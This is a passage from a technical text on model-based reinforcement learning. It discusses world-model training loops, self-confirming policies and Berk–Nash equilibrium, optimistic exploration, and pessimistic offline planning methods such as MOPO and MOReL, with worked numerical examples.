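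Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, ran one or two rounds of such a procedure, adapted from a method called VLAW, with two world models. Ctrl-World was trained on expert demonstrations. Their own model, WorldSync, was also trained on altered expert actions, rollouts of learned policies and a broad sample of feasible movements. With both models, the procedure started from the same policy and had the same budgets for real interaction and generated rollouts.

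| Task | Rounds | Initial success | With Ctrl-World | With WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin dumping (simulated) | 2 | 52% | 57% | 65% |
| Cup stacking | 2 | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Box packing | 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Bread placement | 1 | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Pen collection | 1 | 72% | 64% | 88% |

The data used to train the first world model evidently still matter after a round or two of new data. With a model trained on expert data, the loop didn't improve box packing, and the policy for collecting pens ended up slightly worse. WorldSync also has a different architecture and two additional training losses, so its better results can't be attributed entirely to its broader data. Each real-robot figure comes from 25 trials, so one trial changes it by four percentage points. Because both policies went through the loop, the comparison doesn't measure how much alternating adds over a single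 round of training.

Filters for task progress and for agreement between actions and video removed most of the generated experience. In the simulated task, each world model produced 3,000 rollouts per round. The filters kept 553 of WorldSync's rollouts in the first round and 365 in the second, compared with 452 and 323 of Ctrl-World's.

### What the new data cost

Every round requires real interaction, and the theoretical version wastes most of it because the stopping rule keeps only one transition from a run that lasts 100 steps on average when $\gamma=0.99$. Practical versions keep whole trajectories, as Parthasarathy and colleagues do, but they still used a simulator to execute up to 6,000 planned action sequences per task. Their other method, adversarial fine-tuning, doesn't require these executions, which is a considerable advantage where no simulator exists. Neither method has yet been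 tested on a physical robot.

The early plans are also the worst, and the agent has to carry them out to learn that they are bad. The first funnel controllers could not perform the manoeuvre at all. During training for the hover task, Ross and Bagnell stopped a run whenever the helicopter strayed too far from the hover state, reasoning that someone would have had to recover it. Stopping a run is easy in a simulator, but a real helicopter needs a backup controller that takes over in time.

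Collecting data this way also takes more computation, because the agent has to solve a new planning problem in every round. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting each search from the previous solution. Successive models often differ only slightly, so a few improvement steps may be enough.

### When the planner collects data for another policy

Running the plan corrects the mismatch only for the policy that acts. Some agents contain two policies, and data from the one that acts can leave errors about the other uncorrected.

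TD-MPC2, a widely used method for controlling simulated robots, searches a few steps ahead on a learned model and adds an estimate of the last state's value to the predicted rewards. The value function that supplies this estimate is trained to predict the return of a second policy, a network that proposes actions without any search. But the planner chooses every action in the real environment, so the value function has to estimate the value of actions that the planner seldom takes.

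Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the resulting errors by running the second policy for 100 episodes and comparing its return with the estimate. The estimate was 15% too high for a hopping robot with four action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, it was 746% too high on a sliding task and 2,159% too high on a running task. On the harder tasks, the errors did not shrink as training continued.

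A better planner can even delay the correction of a wrong value estimate. In a small example by Lin and colleagues, the value function overrates one of two end states. From one starting point, the planner finds the other end state, which earns 10, by looking just one step ahead, so it never visits the overrated state and never corrects the estimate. From a different starting point, the wrong estimate misleads it. An agent that only followed its value function would have gone to the overrated state at once and corrected the estimate.

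Searching ahead gives little protection against value errors. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, a search of $H$ steps is guaranteed only to multiply the influence of these errors by $\gamma^{H-1}$, which is a 2% reduction when $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=3$. They also derive a bound in which the gap between the two policies can grow from one round to the next, though they call the bound quite loose.

The remedy takes fewer than ten lines of code. The second policy is trained to choose actions with high estimated value, and it also gets a bonus for choosing actions that the planner was likely to take in the recorded state. This shifts the evaluation of the value function back to actions for which there are data. The planner stays unrestricted, so it can still find new behaviour.

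The change greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks. It more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return after two million steps on 14 humanoid locomotion tasks, with five seeds each. On seven other tasks with dogs and simpler humanoids, the average gain was small and came mostly from the dog tasks. Lin and colleagues also tried a second policy that only imitates the planner and ignores the estimated values. It did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tested it, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from keeping the two policies close together.

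## Plans that their own data never correct

Running a plan can correct the model only about the actions the plan includes. The machine owner who saw only two of ten services work estimates their success rate at 0.2, just below the threshold of 0.207, and so never services the machine again. The new records are consistent with the model, which is right about how often a good machine wears out and that running a worn one leaves it worn. Refitting the model therefore never reveals the loss of 13.9.

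A policy is self-confirming if it is optimal for the model fitted to the data it produces. The best policy can be self-confirming, but so can a bad one, for two reasons. In the owner's case, the model class contains the true model, but the policy avoids the one action that would reveal it. If the class is misspecified, a bad policy can be self-confirming even though the agent keeps trying every action.

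If services really work half the time, there is a 5.5% chance that two or fewer out of ten will work. An owner who saw this would stop servicing and get no new data to correct the low estimate. An owner whose ten services all worked would keep servicing and soon see some fail.

### Agreement under the policy in use

Control engineers studied this problem in the 1970s, in agents that repeatedly compute the maximum likelihood estimate from all data so far and follow the policy that is optimal for it. In 1974 Mandl proved that the estimate converges to the truth if any two candidate models differ on every state-action pair. Mete, Singh and Kumar point out in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning* that this condition fails even for a row of slot machines, because two models can disagree about one machine and agree about the rest. It also fails for the owner, because models with success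 rates of 0.2 and 0.5 make the same predictions until someone services a machine.

Without Mandl's condition, a weaker result holds. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, proved it for a finite set of candidate models, each with its own fixed policy. The estimate converges to some model $P_\infty$ with policy $\pi_\infty$ for which

$$P_\infty(s' \mid s,\pi_\infty(s)) = P(s' \mid s,\pi_\infty(s)) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } s'.$$

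This is closed-loop identification, in which the agent learns how the loop formed by the environment and the policy behaves. The equation applies only to the actions $\pi_\infty(s)$.

A linear system shows how much this leaves open. Let the next state be $s' = as + bu$ plus random noise, and let each step cost $s^2+u^2$. In reality $a=b=1$. An agent that always acts by $u=-0.4s$ sees

$$s' = (a-0.4b)\,s + \text{noise} = 0.6\,s + \text{noise},$$

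so its data determine $a-0.4b$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* makes the same point for systems with many dimensions, where the 2018 paper describes the combined matrix as the best that one can learn under a fixed linear rule. The model with $a=0.747$ and $b=0.368$ also gives 0.6, and $u=-0.4s$ happens to be the optimal rule for that model. An agent that arrives at this estimate has no reason to change its behaviour. The truly optimal rule is $u=-0.618s$. If the noise has variance 1, it costs 1.62 per step on average, compared with 1.81 for the rule in use.

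Closed-loop identification also settles the direction of the remaining error. Let $J$ now be the average reward per step, which this literature normally uses. If $\pi_\infty$ is optimal for $P_\infty$, then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,P_\infty) = J(\pi_\infty,P_\infty) = J(\pi_\infty,P) \le \max_\pi J(\pi,P).$$

The second equality holds because the model and the environment behave alike under $\pi_\infty$. So the return that the final model predicts for $\pi_\infty$ is never higher than the best return achievable in the environment, and it may be lower. After a single round of planning, the optimizer's curse makes the predicted return too high on average. But when the agent keeps acting on its plans, it discovers the overestimates, and the remaining errors are underestimates of the returns of policies it doesn't use.

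### A perfect prediction at the wrong action

In the earlier $u^2$ system, action $u$ leads to state $u^2$ and every candidate model has the form $s'=\theta u$. An agent that pooled its own data eventually found the right action. This is no longer true if actions have a cost. Suppose the agent has to minimise

$$(s'-1)^2 + 0.5u^2.$$

For a given $\theta$, the best action according to the model is $u=\theta/(\theta^2+0.5)$. Data collected at a single action $u$ give the estimate $\theta=u$. The only positive value that satisfies both equations is $u=\theta=\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. An agent that starts with data near 0.5 and pools all its batches approaches this value quickly. Its first three plans are 0.667, 0.699 and 0.704.

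The true optimum is $u=0.87$, where the cost is 0.4375. At 0.71 the cost is 0.50, exactly as the model predicts.

| At $u=0.71$ | Model | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change in next state per unit of $u$ | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Change in cost per unit of $u$ | 0 | −0.71 |

The model correctly predicts what happens at the point the agent visits, but it predicts only half the true effect of changing the action. Under the model, the extra effort of pushing harder would cancel out the gain in accuracy, so the agent stays where it is, even though in the environment the gain would outweigh the effort.

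When actions were free, the agent could reduce the cost to zero by landing on 1, which only required a model that correctly predicted where it landed. When the agent must trade effort against accuracy, its model also needs the right slope. Low prediction error on the plan's own data, even zero error, is therefore no evidence that the plan is optimal.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Borkar and Varaiya discuss only briefly what happens when the true model is outside the class. Economists later made this the main case, because people and firms often reason with models that are too simple. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, describe where such an agent can end up. Their agent holds a belief $b$, which gives each candidate model $P_\theta$ a probability, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Let $m(s,a)$ be the long-run share of time that the agent spends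 on each state-action pair. A policy $\pi$ and its shares $m$ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief $b$ satisfies three conditions:

1. $\pi$ is optimal for the average model $\sum_\theta b(\theta)P_\theta$.
2. $b$ gives positive probability only to the best-fitting models, with $m$ as the data distribution.
3. $m$ is stationary under $\pi$ in the true environment, so following $\pi$ reproduces the same shares.

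The first condition is the only one that involves planning, and the third is the only one that involves the environment alone. The second connects them because the policy determines the data, and the data determine which models fit best. In the $u^2$ system with a cost on actions, $u=0.71$ satisfies all three conditions when the belief puts all its probability on $\theta=0.71$.

The definition covers both kinds of self-confirming policy. If the class contains the true model but the policy leaves some pairs untried, $m$ is zero at those pairs, so the second condition allows any belief about them that the class permits. The owner who never services is in such an equilibrium. If the class contains the true model and the data always identify it, the equilibria are exactly the optimal policies.

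Esponda and Pouzo prove that every problem with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium, under mild conditions on the model class. Their proof does not cover two of their three examples, which are continuous. Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2023), in *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the proof to many continuous problems.

#### A monopolist who misreads demand

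In the remaining example, which is finite, a monopolist sets a low or a high price each day and sells at most one unit. A sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely, but the monopolist believes that demand depends only on the current price. Suppose the prices are 10 and 18, production is free, and the true chances of a sale are as follows.

| | Price 10 | Price 18 |
|---|---|---|
| After a day without a sale | 0.2 | 0.1 |
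| After a day with a sale | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With these numbers, always charging 10 gives the highest average profit. The monopolist then sells on two thirds of days and earns 6.67 a day.

The monopolist's model has one number for each price, the chance of a sale at that price. The best-fitting number is a weighted average of the two rows of the table. The weights depend on how often there was a sale the day before, and therefore on the pricing policy. The next table shows what the monopolist would conclude about each price after usually charging one and rarely trying the other.

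| Pricing policy | Apparent profit at 10 | Apparent profit at 18 | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost always 10 | 6.67 | 7.80 | 6.67 |
| each price half the time, at random | 4.63 | 5.18 | 4.90 |
| almost always 18 | 3.40 | 3.60 | 3.60 |

While the usual price is 10, trials at 18 look profitable because they mostly follow a cheap sale. The monopolist raises prices, customers return less often, and both prices start to look worse. But 18 still looks better than 10, so the monopolist ends up charging 18 every day and earning 3.60, little more than half of what was possible. An occasional day at 10 does not reveal the mistake, because most of these days follow a day without a sale, and one cheap day is too short to rebuild demand.

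The agent here tries both prices and has ample records of each. Its model merges two states, as did the model of the owner who recorded only "worn". Esponda and Pouzo call an equilibrium perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in which the agent must take every action with some small probability. Always charging 18 is a perfect equilibrium in this sense.

Always charging 10 is also an equilibrium if the monopolist is certain that nobody would buy at 18. This belief is wrong, but the monopolist never tests it, and it sustains the best policy. A few trials at 18 would correct the belief and start the decline to 3.60.

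If the high price is 16 instead of 18, it looks better than 10 while the monopolist charges 10, and worse while the monopolist charges 16. The only perfect equilibrium is then to charge 16 at random on 44% of days, where both prices appear to earn 4.80, so the definition has to allow randomised policies. For other numbers, Esponda and Pouzo find that the monopolist charges too little, because the model does not show how well the high price does after a sale.

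#### A worker who expects too few offers

In another of their examples, a worker decides which wage offers to accept and estimates how often offers arrive. Dismissals are more common in bad times, when offers are scarce, but the worker believes the chance of an offer is always the same. The worker learns about offers only while unemployed, and someone who has just lost a job sees fewer than average. So the estimate is too low, and the worker accepts wages that a better-informed person would refuse. When the worker accepts more jobs, a larger share of their unemployment follows dismissals, which lowers the estimate further. A worker who refused every offer would earn nothing but would estimate the chance of an offer correctly.

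Examples are less informative about how large the loss from such mistakes can be in general. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) derives an upper bound on this loss in terms of features of the decision problem.

### Optimism

When the model class contains the true transition model, the agent can correct a mistaken plan by trying actions that look worse under its current model. Optimistic exploration is less wasteful than trying every action equally often, because it favors actions that might be better than the current plan.

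R-MAX treats any state-action pair with too few records as if it led to the highest possible reward forever. Suppose the owner requires 25 records. The owner has enough records of running a good or a worn machine, but only ten of servicing, so the model values a service at $10/(1-0.9)=100$ and the plan is to service. After fifteen more services, there is a 98% probability that the estimated success rate is above the threshold, in which case the owner continues servicing because the data support it. Requiring more records would lower the remaining risk but would mean more trials if services turn out to be useless.

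An optimistic plan either performs well or learns something, and the argument for this is short. Let $\tilde P$ be the optimistic model, let $\hat\pi$ be optimal for it, and suppose that it is right about all pairs with enough records. Let $\tau$ be the first time the agent takes a pair without enough. Until then, the model and the environment behave alike. With rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and $J$ again the discounted return,

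$$J(\pi^*,P)-J(\hat\pi,P) \le J(\hat\pi,\tilde P)-J(\hat\pi,P) \le \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\,\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first inequality holds because the optimal value in the optimistic model is at least as high as the optimal value in the environment. If the largest possible return is 100 and the plan's expected return is more than 5 below the optimum, then $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$ exceeds 0.05, so the agent has at least a 5% chance of reaching a poorly known pair and adding to its records. Such losses can't continue forever, because each pair needs only a fixed number of records. In a self-confirming trap, the plan also falls short of the optimum, but the agent collects no data that would correct it.

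Upper confidence methods are less extreme. They keep all models that are plausible given the data and plan with the one that has the best predicted outcome. For two successes in ten services, the usual 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.03 to 0.56, so the owner plans with 0.56 and chooses to service. If services never worked, an owner starting without records would stop servicing after sixteen failures, when the upper end of the interval falls below 0.207.

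Regret, the standard measure of the reward lost to exploration, is how much less total reward the agent collects over $T$ steps than the best policy would. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that for slot machines with unknown success rates, regret must grow at least in proportion to $\log T$, and they gave an upper confidence method that achieves this. The chance of error in their intervals shrinks like $1/t$, so the agent never permanently abandons a machine after a few bad results. Mete, Singh and Kumar report that upper confidence methods also achieve $\log T$ regret in finite decision processes.

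### Estimates biased toward rewarding models

Kumar and Becker proposed another remedy in 1982, before the word "regret" had this meaning. Closed-loop identification leaves the agent with a model that promises too little, so they gave the estimate a bias in the opposite direction. Instead of maximising the likelihood alone, the agent chooses the model that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\max_\pi J(\pi,P_\theta) + \sum_{k=1}^{t} \log P_\theta(s_k \mid s_{k-1},a_{k-1}).$$

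In control problems with costs instead of rewards, the same term favours models with a low optimal cost. The weight $\alpha(t)$ has to grow without limit, but more slowly than $t$.

The owner's case shows why both requirements are needed, with the discounted return in place of the average. Two successes in ten trials favor a success rate of 0.2 over 0.5 by 1.9 in log-likelihood. The difference stays at 1.9 while the owner runs only worn machines, because the new records fit both rates equally well. The predicted return is 13.9 higher at a rate of 0.5, so once the weight $\alpha$ exceeds 0.14, the bias outweighs the old evidence and the owner services again. If the weight were constant, a sufficiently unlucky start could outweigh the bias forever. Once the owner services, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of trials, and the bias must grow more slowly so that the evidence eventually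 outweighs it.

Kumar and Becker proved that the average reward then reaches its optimum. According to *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Kumar, 2020), the analysis assumes irreducibility, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The machine meets this assumption only if the owner sometimes services it.

Recent work has shown that the method's regret also grows like $\log T$ in finite decision processes. In a simulated process with 20 states and 20 actions, its regret was clearly lower than that of one upper confidence method and one method that acts on randomly drawn plausible models. Finding the best model is the hard part, because each candidate requires solving a separate planning problem. Mete, Singh and Kumar say that doing this efficiently is an open problem.

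Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, use an approximation for neural networks. They observe that the Dreamer agents use certainty equivalence, so they face the same closed-loop problem. Their version of DreamerV3, one of these agents, adds a term to the model's training loss. When a rollout goes better than expected, the term makes its transitions more probable, much as ordinary policy training makes successful actions more probable. The loss on real data pulls the model back toward the true dynamics wherever there are data.

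On a benchmark of Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience and ten seeds, the average score rose from 97% to 153% of the human level, though a few games can dominate such an average. In longer runs on two games known to need a lot of exploration, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 on Private Eye and matched it on Montezuma's Revenge. The Kumar–Becker theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so the support for this version is experimental.

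### Adding noise in linear-quadratic control

In linear systems with quadratic costs, the agent can explore by adding a small random amount $e$ to each action. In the example with $u=-0.4s$, the next state becomes

$$s' = 0.6\,s + b\,e + \text{noise}.$$

Since $e$ is independent of the state, the agent can estimate $b$ from how $s'$ varies with $e$. It already knows that $a-0.4b=0.6$, so it can then solve for $a$.

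The question is how much noise to add. If $e$ has variance $v$, the disturbance itself costs an amount proportional to $v$ per step. After $t$ steps, the squared error in the estimate of $b$ is roughly proportional to $1/(vt)$. A slightly wrong control rule costs an amount proportional to the square of its error, because the cost curve is flat at the optimum. The loss per step is therefore about

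$$c_1 v + \frac{c_2}{vt}$$

for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. It is lowest when $v$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, and the loss per step is then proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ too. Added up over $T$ steps, this gives a regret proportional to $\sqrt T$. A run a hundred times as long costs ten times as much in total, and the average loss per step goes to zero.

This is a rough calculation, not a proof. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues cite several works, including Simchowitz and Foster (2020), that prove regret in linear-quadratic systems can grow more slowly than $T$. The 2011 optimistic method of Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári also has regret of order $\sqrt T$, but the agent must search a set of plausible models for the most promising one, which is a difficult optimisation problem. With added noise, the agent can keep using the ordinary estimate and plan.

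### Exploring with a misspecified class

All of these methods rely on the true model being in the class. In the $u^2$ system with a cost on actions, none of them finds the best action, 0.87, because the action planned on any model in the class, $\theta/(\theta^2+0.5)$, is at most 0.71.

| How the agent arrives at $\theta$ | $\theta$ | Planned action | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own data only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
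| optimism, for instance $\theta=1$ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| actions spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| data at the best action, 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

Under the model fitted to its own data, the self-confirming policy looks better than every alternative. An optimistic agent favours a larger $\theta$, because a system that responds strongly takes less effort to control, and the agent then pushes less. Even data from the best action lead the agent away from that action, because the fitted model again has the wrong slope.

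Trying a nearby action would expose the error. At $u=0.75$ the cost is 0.47, which is lower than the model's predicted minimum of 0.50. But an agent that only refits $\theta$ to this result returns to 0.71. It also needs a more flexible model, such as $s'=c+\theta u$ with a free constant $c$. Fitted to small variations around the current action, this model has the correct slope there. Starting from 0.71, the next two plans are 0.85 and 0.864, and the process settles at the true optimum, even though the model is still a straight line and the system is a curve. The variations are necessary because data at a single action can't separate $c$ from $\theta$.

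For the monopolist, the corresponding change is to let the chance of a sale depend on whether there was a sale the day before. Trying both prices then reveals all four probabilities. With the old model, more trials only make the monopolist more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### When experimentation has negative value

Esponda and Pouzo define the value of experimentation as the expected future return of an agent that updates its belief after each observation, minus that of an agent that plans as if its present belief would never change. They show that this value can be negative in problems with several steps. This is surprising because information normally can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it.

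Their example has two possible environments, X and Y, and the model class contains both. A safe investment pays 2/3 in either. The agent can instead pay 1/3 for the option to invest one period later. X then leads to one state and Y to another, so the state reveals the environment. In each state, the agent can choose between the safe investment and a risky one. The risky investment always pays nothing, because it would pay 3 only in the environment that does not lead to that state.

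Suppose the agent considers X and Y equally likely and $\gamma=0.9$. If it treats this belief as fixed, it expects the risky investment to pay 1.5 in either state and values the option at $-1/3+0.9\times1.5=1.02$. This is more than the safe investment's 2/3, so it buys the option. An agent that anticipates its own learning knows that it will choose the safe investment later, so it values the option at $-1/3+0.9\times2/3=0.27$ and invests safely at once. Before discounting, the value of experimentation is $2/3-1.5=-0.83$.

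The negative value measures how much the fixed-belief agent overrates the option, not harm from the information. The agent expects a payoff that is possible only if it stays ignorant. It plans on the average of the two models, in which the state and the payoff are independent, although they are not independent in either environment. Misspecification does not contribute to this error.

The example also shows a limit on what Berk–Nash equilibrium can predict. A patient agent that anticipates its own learning may choose the safe investment forever, but no equilibrium contains that choice because the definition evaluates every plan with a fixed belief. Esponda and Pouzo therefore prove that stable behaviour is an equilibrium only if the agent is impatient enough or no longer expects any action to change its belief. They do not claim that behaviour always becomes stable.

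## Planning from a fixed data set

An agent that can still act can correct its overestimates by running its plans. A hospital planning from ten years of treatment records, or a factory that can't experiment on a running line, can't correct them this way before the plan goes into use. It also can't add data that the data-collection policy left out of the log.

Model exploitation is the planner's tendency to choose actions whose value the estimated model overstates. One cause is the optimizer's curse. Another is that a neural network produces predictions even for state-action pairs far from its data, and a planner that searches widely enough will find predictions that are far too favorable.

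The main remedy is pessimism, the reverse of optimism, which makes poorly known pairs look worse to the planner. In the earlier example of the 21 routes, suppose the agent subtracts $1.84/\sqrt n$ from the success rate of a route with $n$ tries. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is then at least a 95% chance that no route's true rate is below its reduced estimate. The estimate for the good route, with 80 successes in 100 tries, falls from 0.80 to 0.62, while the estimate for a route with four successes in four tries falls from 1 to 0.08. The agent now takes the good route practically every time, whereas the ordinary planner took a bad one in more than 70% of cases.

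In the machine example, planning with the lower end of the confidence interval leads to the wrong plan. Four of ten services worked, which gives a 95% interval for the success rate of 0.12 to 0.74. Servicing is worthwhile only if the success rate is above 0.207, so an owner who plans with 0.12 never services the machine and loses 13.9. Certainty equivalence, which uses the observed rate of 0.4, would have led to the right plan from the same log. With the same share of successes, the lower end of the interval would pass the threshold after about 25 services.

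### A penalty for model error

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to problems with many steps. It leaves the estimated transitions unchanged and lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong.

The size of the penalty comes from the mirrored simulation lemma, which averages the error in expected next-state value over the pairs that a policy visits in the model. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in size, no state's value exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. Let $u(s,a)$ be an upper limit on the model's error for a pair, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated next-state probabilities. The error in expected value is then at most $u(s,a)\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the agent plans with the reward

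$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Write $U(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of $u$ along a rollout of $\pi$ in the model. The lemma implies that the model's value for any policy is within $\lambda U(\pi)$ of the true value. For the planned policy $\hat\pi$ and any other policy $\pi$, it follows that

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\hat\pi,P) &\ge J(\hat\pi,\hat P) - \lambda U(\hat\pi) \\
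&\ge J(\pi,\hat P) - \lambda U(\pi) \\
&\ge J(\pi,P) - 2\lambda U(\pi).
\end{aligned}$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest return under the penalised reward. So $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the penalised model, and the guarantee is informative only when comparing it with policies on which the estimated model is accurate. If the environment-optimal policy $\pi^*$ visits poorly known state-action pairs, $U(\pi^*)$ is large and the guarantee gives only a loose bound on how far the return of $\hat\pi$ falls below that of $\pi^*$.

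The estimation policy $\pi_b$ usually has a small $U$, since the model was fitted to its data, so Yu and colleagues expect the plan to do at least about as well as $\pi_b$. But it can do worse. The cautious owner's plan is worth 61.4, less than the 64.6 of the policy that produced the log, because that policy also relied on some of the poorly known services.

The theoretical $\lambda$ is so large that, at $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 on a pair subtracts 99% of the largest reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by hand. Computing $u$ would require the true transitions, which are unknown, so they estimate it with an ensemble, a set of networks fitted separately to the same log, each of which predicts a normal distribution for the next state. They use the largest predicted standard deviation in the ensemble as $u$ and acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

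A plan made with a penalty can score well above the best run in its data, even on a new task. In one test of MOPO, the data came from a simulated half-cheetah learning to run, and the new reward was for jumping while running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under this reward. MOPO scored 4,017, and the same kind of planner without a penalty scored 2,971. In a second test, an ant that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle, and the scores were 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it.

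### An absorbing state for unknown pairs

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard line instead of applying a graded penalty. Their method has four steps.

1. Fit a transition model to the log.
2. Label a pair "known" if the model's error on it is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$, and "unknown" otherwise.
3. Change the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives the lowest possible reward at every step.
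4. Plan on the changed model.

MOReL reverses the optimistic method R-MAX by giving unfamiliar state-action pairs a low value instead of a high one. An agent that takes a risky step in MOReL loses all the reward that would have followed, whereas MOPO penalizes only that step and lets the agent return to familiar states.

Suppose rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the starting state is known and the planner finds the optimum. Let $\tau$ be the first time that the environment-optimal policy takes an unknown pair. Kidambi and colleagues prove that

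$$J(\pi^*,P)-J(\hat\pi,P) \le \frac{4\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau].$$

More data reduces $\alpha$, but the second term remains if the estimation policy never tries some of the state-action pairs that the best policy visits. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=1$, values can differ by at most 200. The second term is then 73 if the best policy first reaches an unknown pair after 100 steps, and 1.3 if it does so after 500.

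Some of this loss is unavoidable. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of discounted time that the best policy spends on pairs missing from the log. For small $\epsilon$ and any $\gamma$ of at least 0.95, Kidambi and colleagues construct an environment and an estimation policy for which every policy learned from the log alone loses at least

$$\frac{R}{4(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

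For $\gamma=0.99$, $R=1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, this is 0.54, while the corresponding upper bound for MOReL is 20. The two grow at the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, but their constants leave a wide gap between them.

In practice, the method labels a state-action pair unknown if any two of four networks predict next states that are too far apart. Kidambi and colleagues compared this method with planning on the unaltered model. On three simulated robots, the policy trained on the unaltered model often improved at first, then got worse after a few hundred updates, as expected if it was learning to exploit the model's errors. With the HALT state, the real return rose almost steadily, and the predicted return never went far above it.

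They also varied the estimation policy while keeping the amount of data fixed. One log came from an untrained policy that acted at random, and the other from a partly trained one.

| Simulated robot | Return of the plan, random log | Return of the plan, partly trained log |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 |
| Walker2d | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| Ant | 1,001 | 3,663 |

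Random actions vary more, but a robot that moves at random falls over before it reaches the states a good gait passes through. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ends its rollouts in an absorbing state like HALT, with a reward of zero.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

MOPO trains its policy on short rollouts, a technique from MBPO. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO for agents that keep collecting data. The agent picks a recorded state at random, uses the model to generate $k$ steps from it under the current policy, and stores those steps as training data.

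Short rollouts limit the build-up of model errors, but each one starts from a state that an old policy reached. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the distance between the old and current policies' action probabilities, and $\epsilon_{m'}$ the model's error on the current policy's data. Rearranged slightly, the bound by Janner and colleagues allows the true return to fall below the return of the branched rollouts by at most

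$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

A longer rollout reduces the first term, since the current policy has more steps in which to take over, and increases the second. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps tightens the bound as long as

$$\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a difference between the policies of $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is 0.05 and 11 if it is 0.09. If the model error is as large as the difference between the policies, the bound is best when the model is not used.

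An agent usually knows only the error $\epsilon_m$ on the old policy's data. Without assumptions about how well the model generalises, Janner and colleagues have to allow for an error of $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$ on the current policy's data. This always exceeds $\epsilon_\pi$, so the best rollout length is zero. They therefore measured how the error grows as the policy changes, and found that it grows more slowly for models trained on more data. The justification for the method rests on this measurement, because the bound is far too loose to guarantee anything. Even at the best length of 69 steps, the bound allows a gap of about 1,690, when no policy can be worth more than 100.

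In their hopper experiments, a rollout length that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate over that length, and with 500 steps the agent didn't learn effectively. The model tended to underestimate real returns, so the policy wasn't exploiting it.

That agent could correct its model with new data, but short rollouts alone are less reliable when the data set is fixed. Yu and colleagues compared MBPO with MOPO, which adds the penalty, on D4RL, a collection of fixed data sets that became the standard benchmark. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On data that mixed expert and weaker runs, adding the penalty raised the score from 10 to 63 on the half-cheetah and from 8 to 45 on the walker.

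### What an ensemble can miss

In the same comparison, the penalty lowered the score on the mixed expert data for the hopper from 56 to 24, while imitating the recorded actions scored 112. A plan so much worse than an available policy suggests that $u$ was not a tight upper limit on the model error.

MOPO estimates the model's error $u$ from the standard deviation its networks predict. A network trained by maximum likelihood predicts a large standard deviation wherever the environment is random, even if it has learned the exact probabilities from a million records. The penalty then discourages actions whose outcomes are random, even when the model predicts their probabilities accurately.

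MOReL's measure, the disagreement between networks, avoids this problem but has the opposite one, because the networks can all make the same wrong prediction. In the $u^2$ system, every model fitted to actions near 0.5 predicts that the action 2 leads to state 1, but it leads to state 4. Because the models agree, no penalty applies, and the pessimistic agent makes the same bad plan as the ordinary one. An ensemble trained on a long version of the foreman's log, which leaves out the machine's heat, would likewise agree on a success rate of 0.18. Disagreement reveals thin data, but it doesn't reliably reveal a misspecified model class or missing information.

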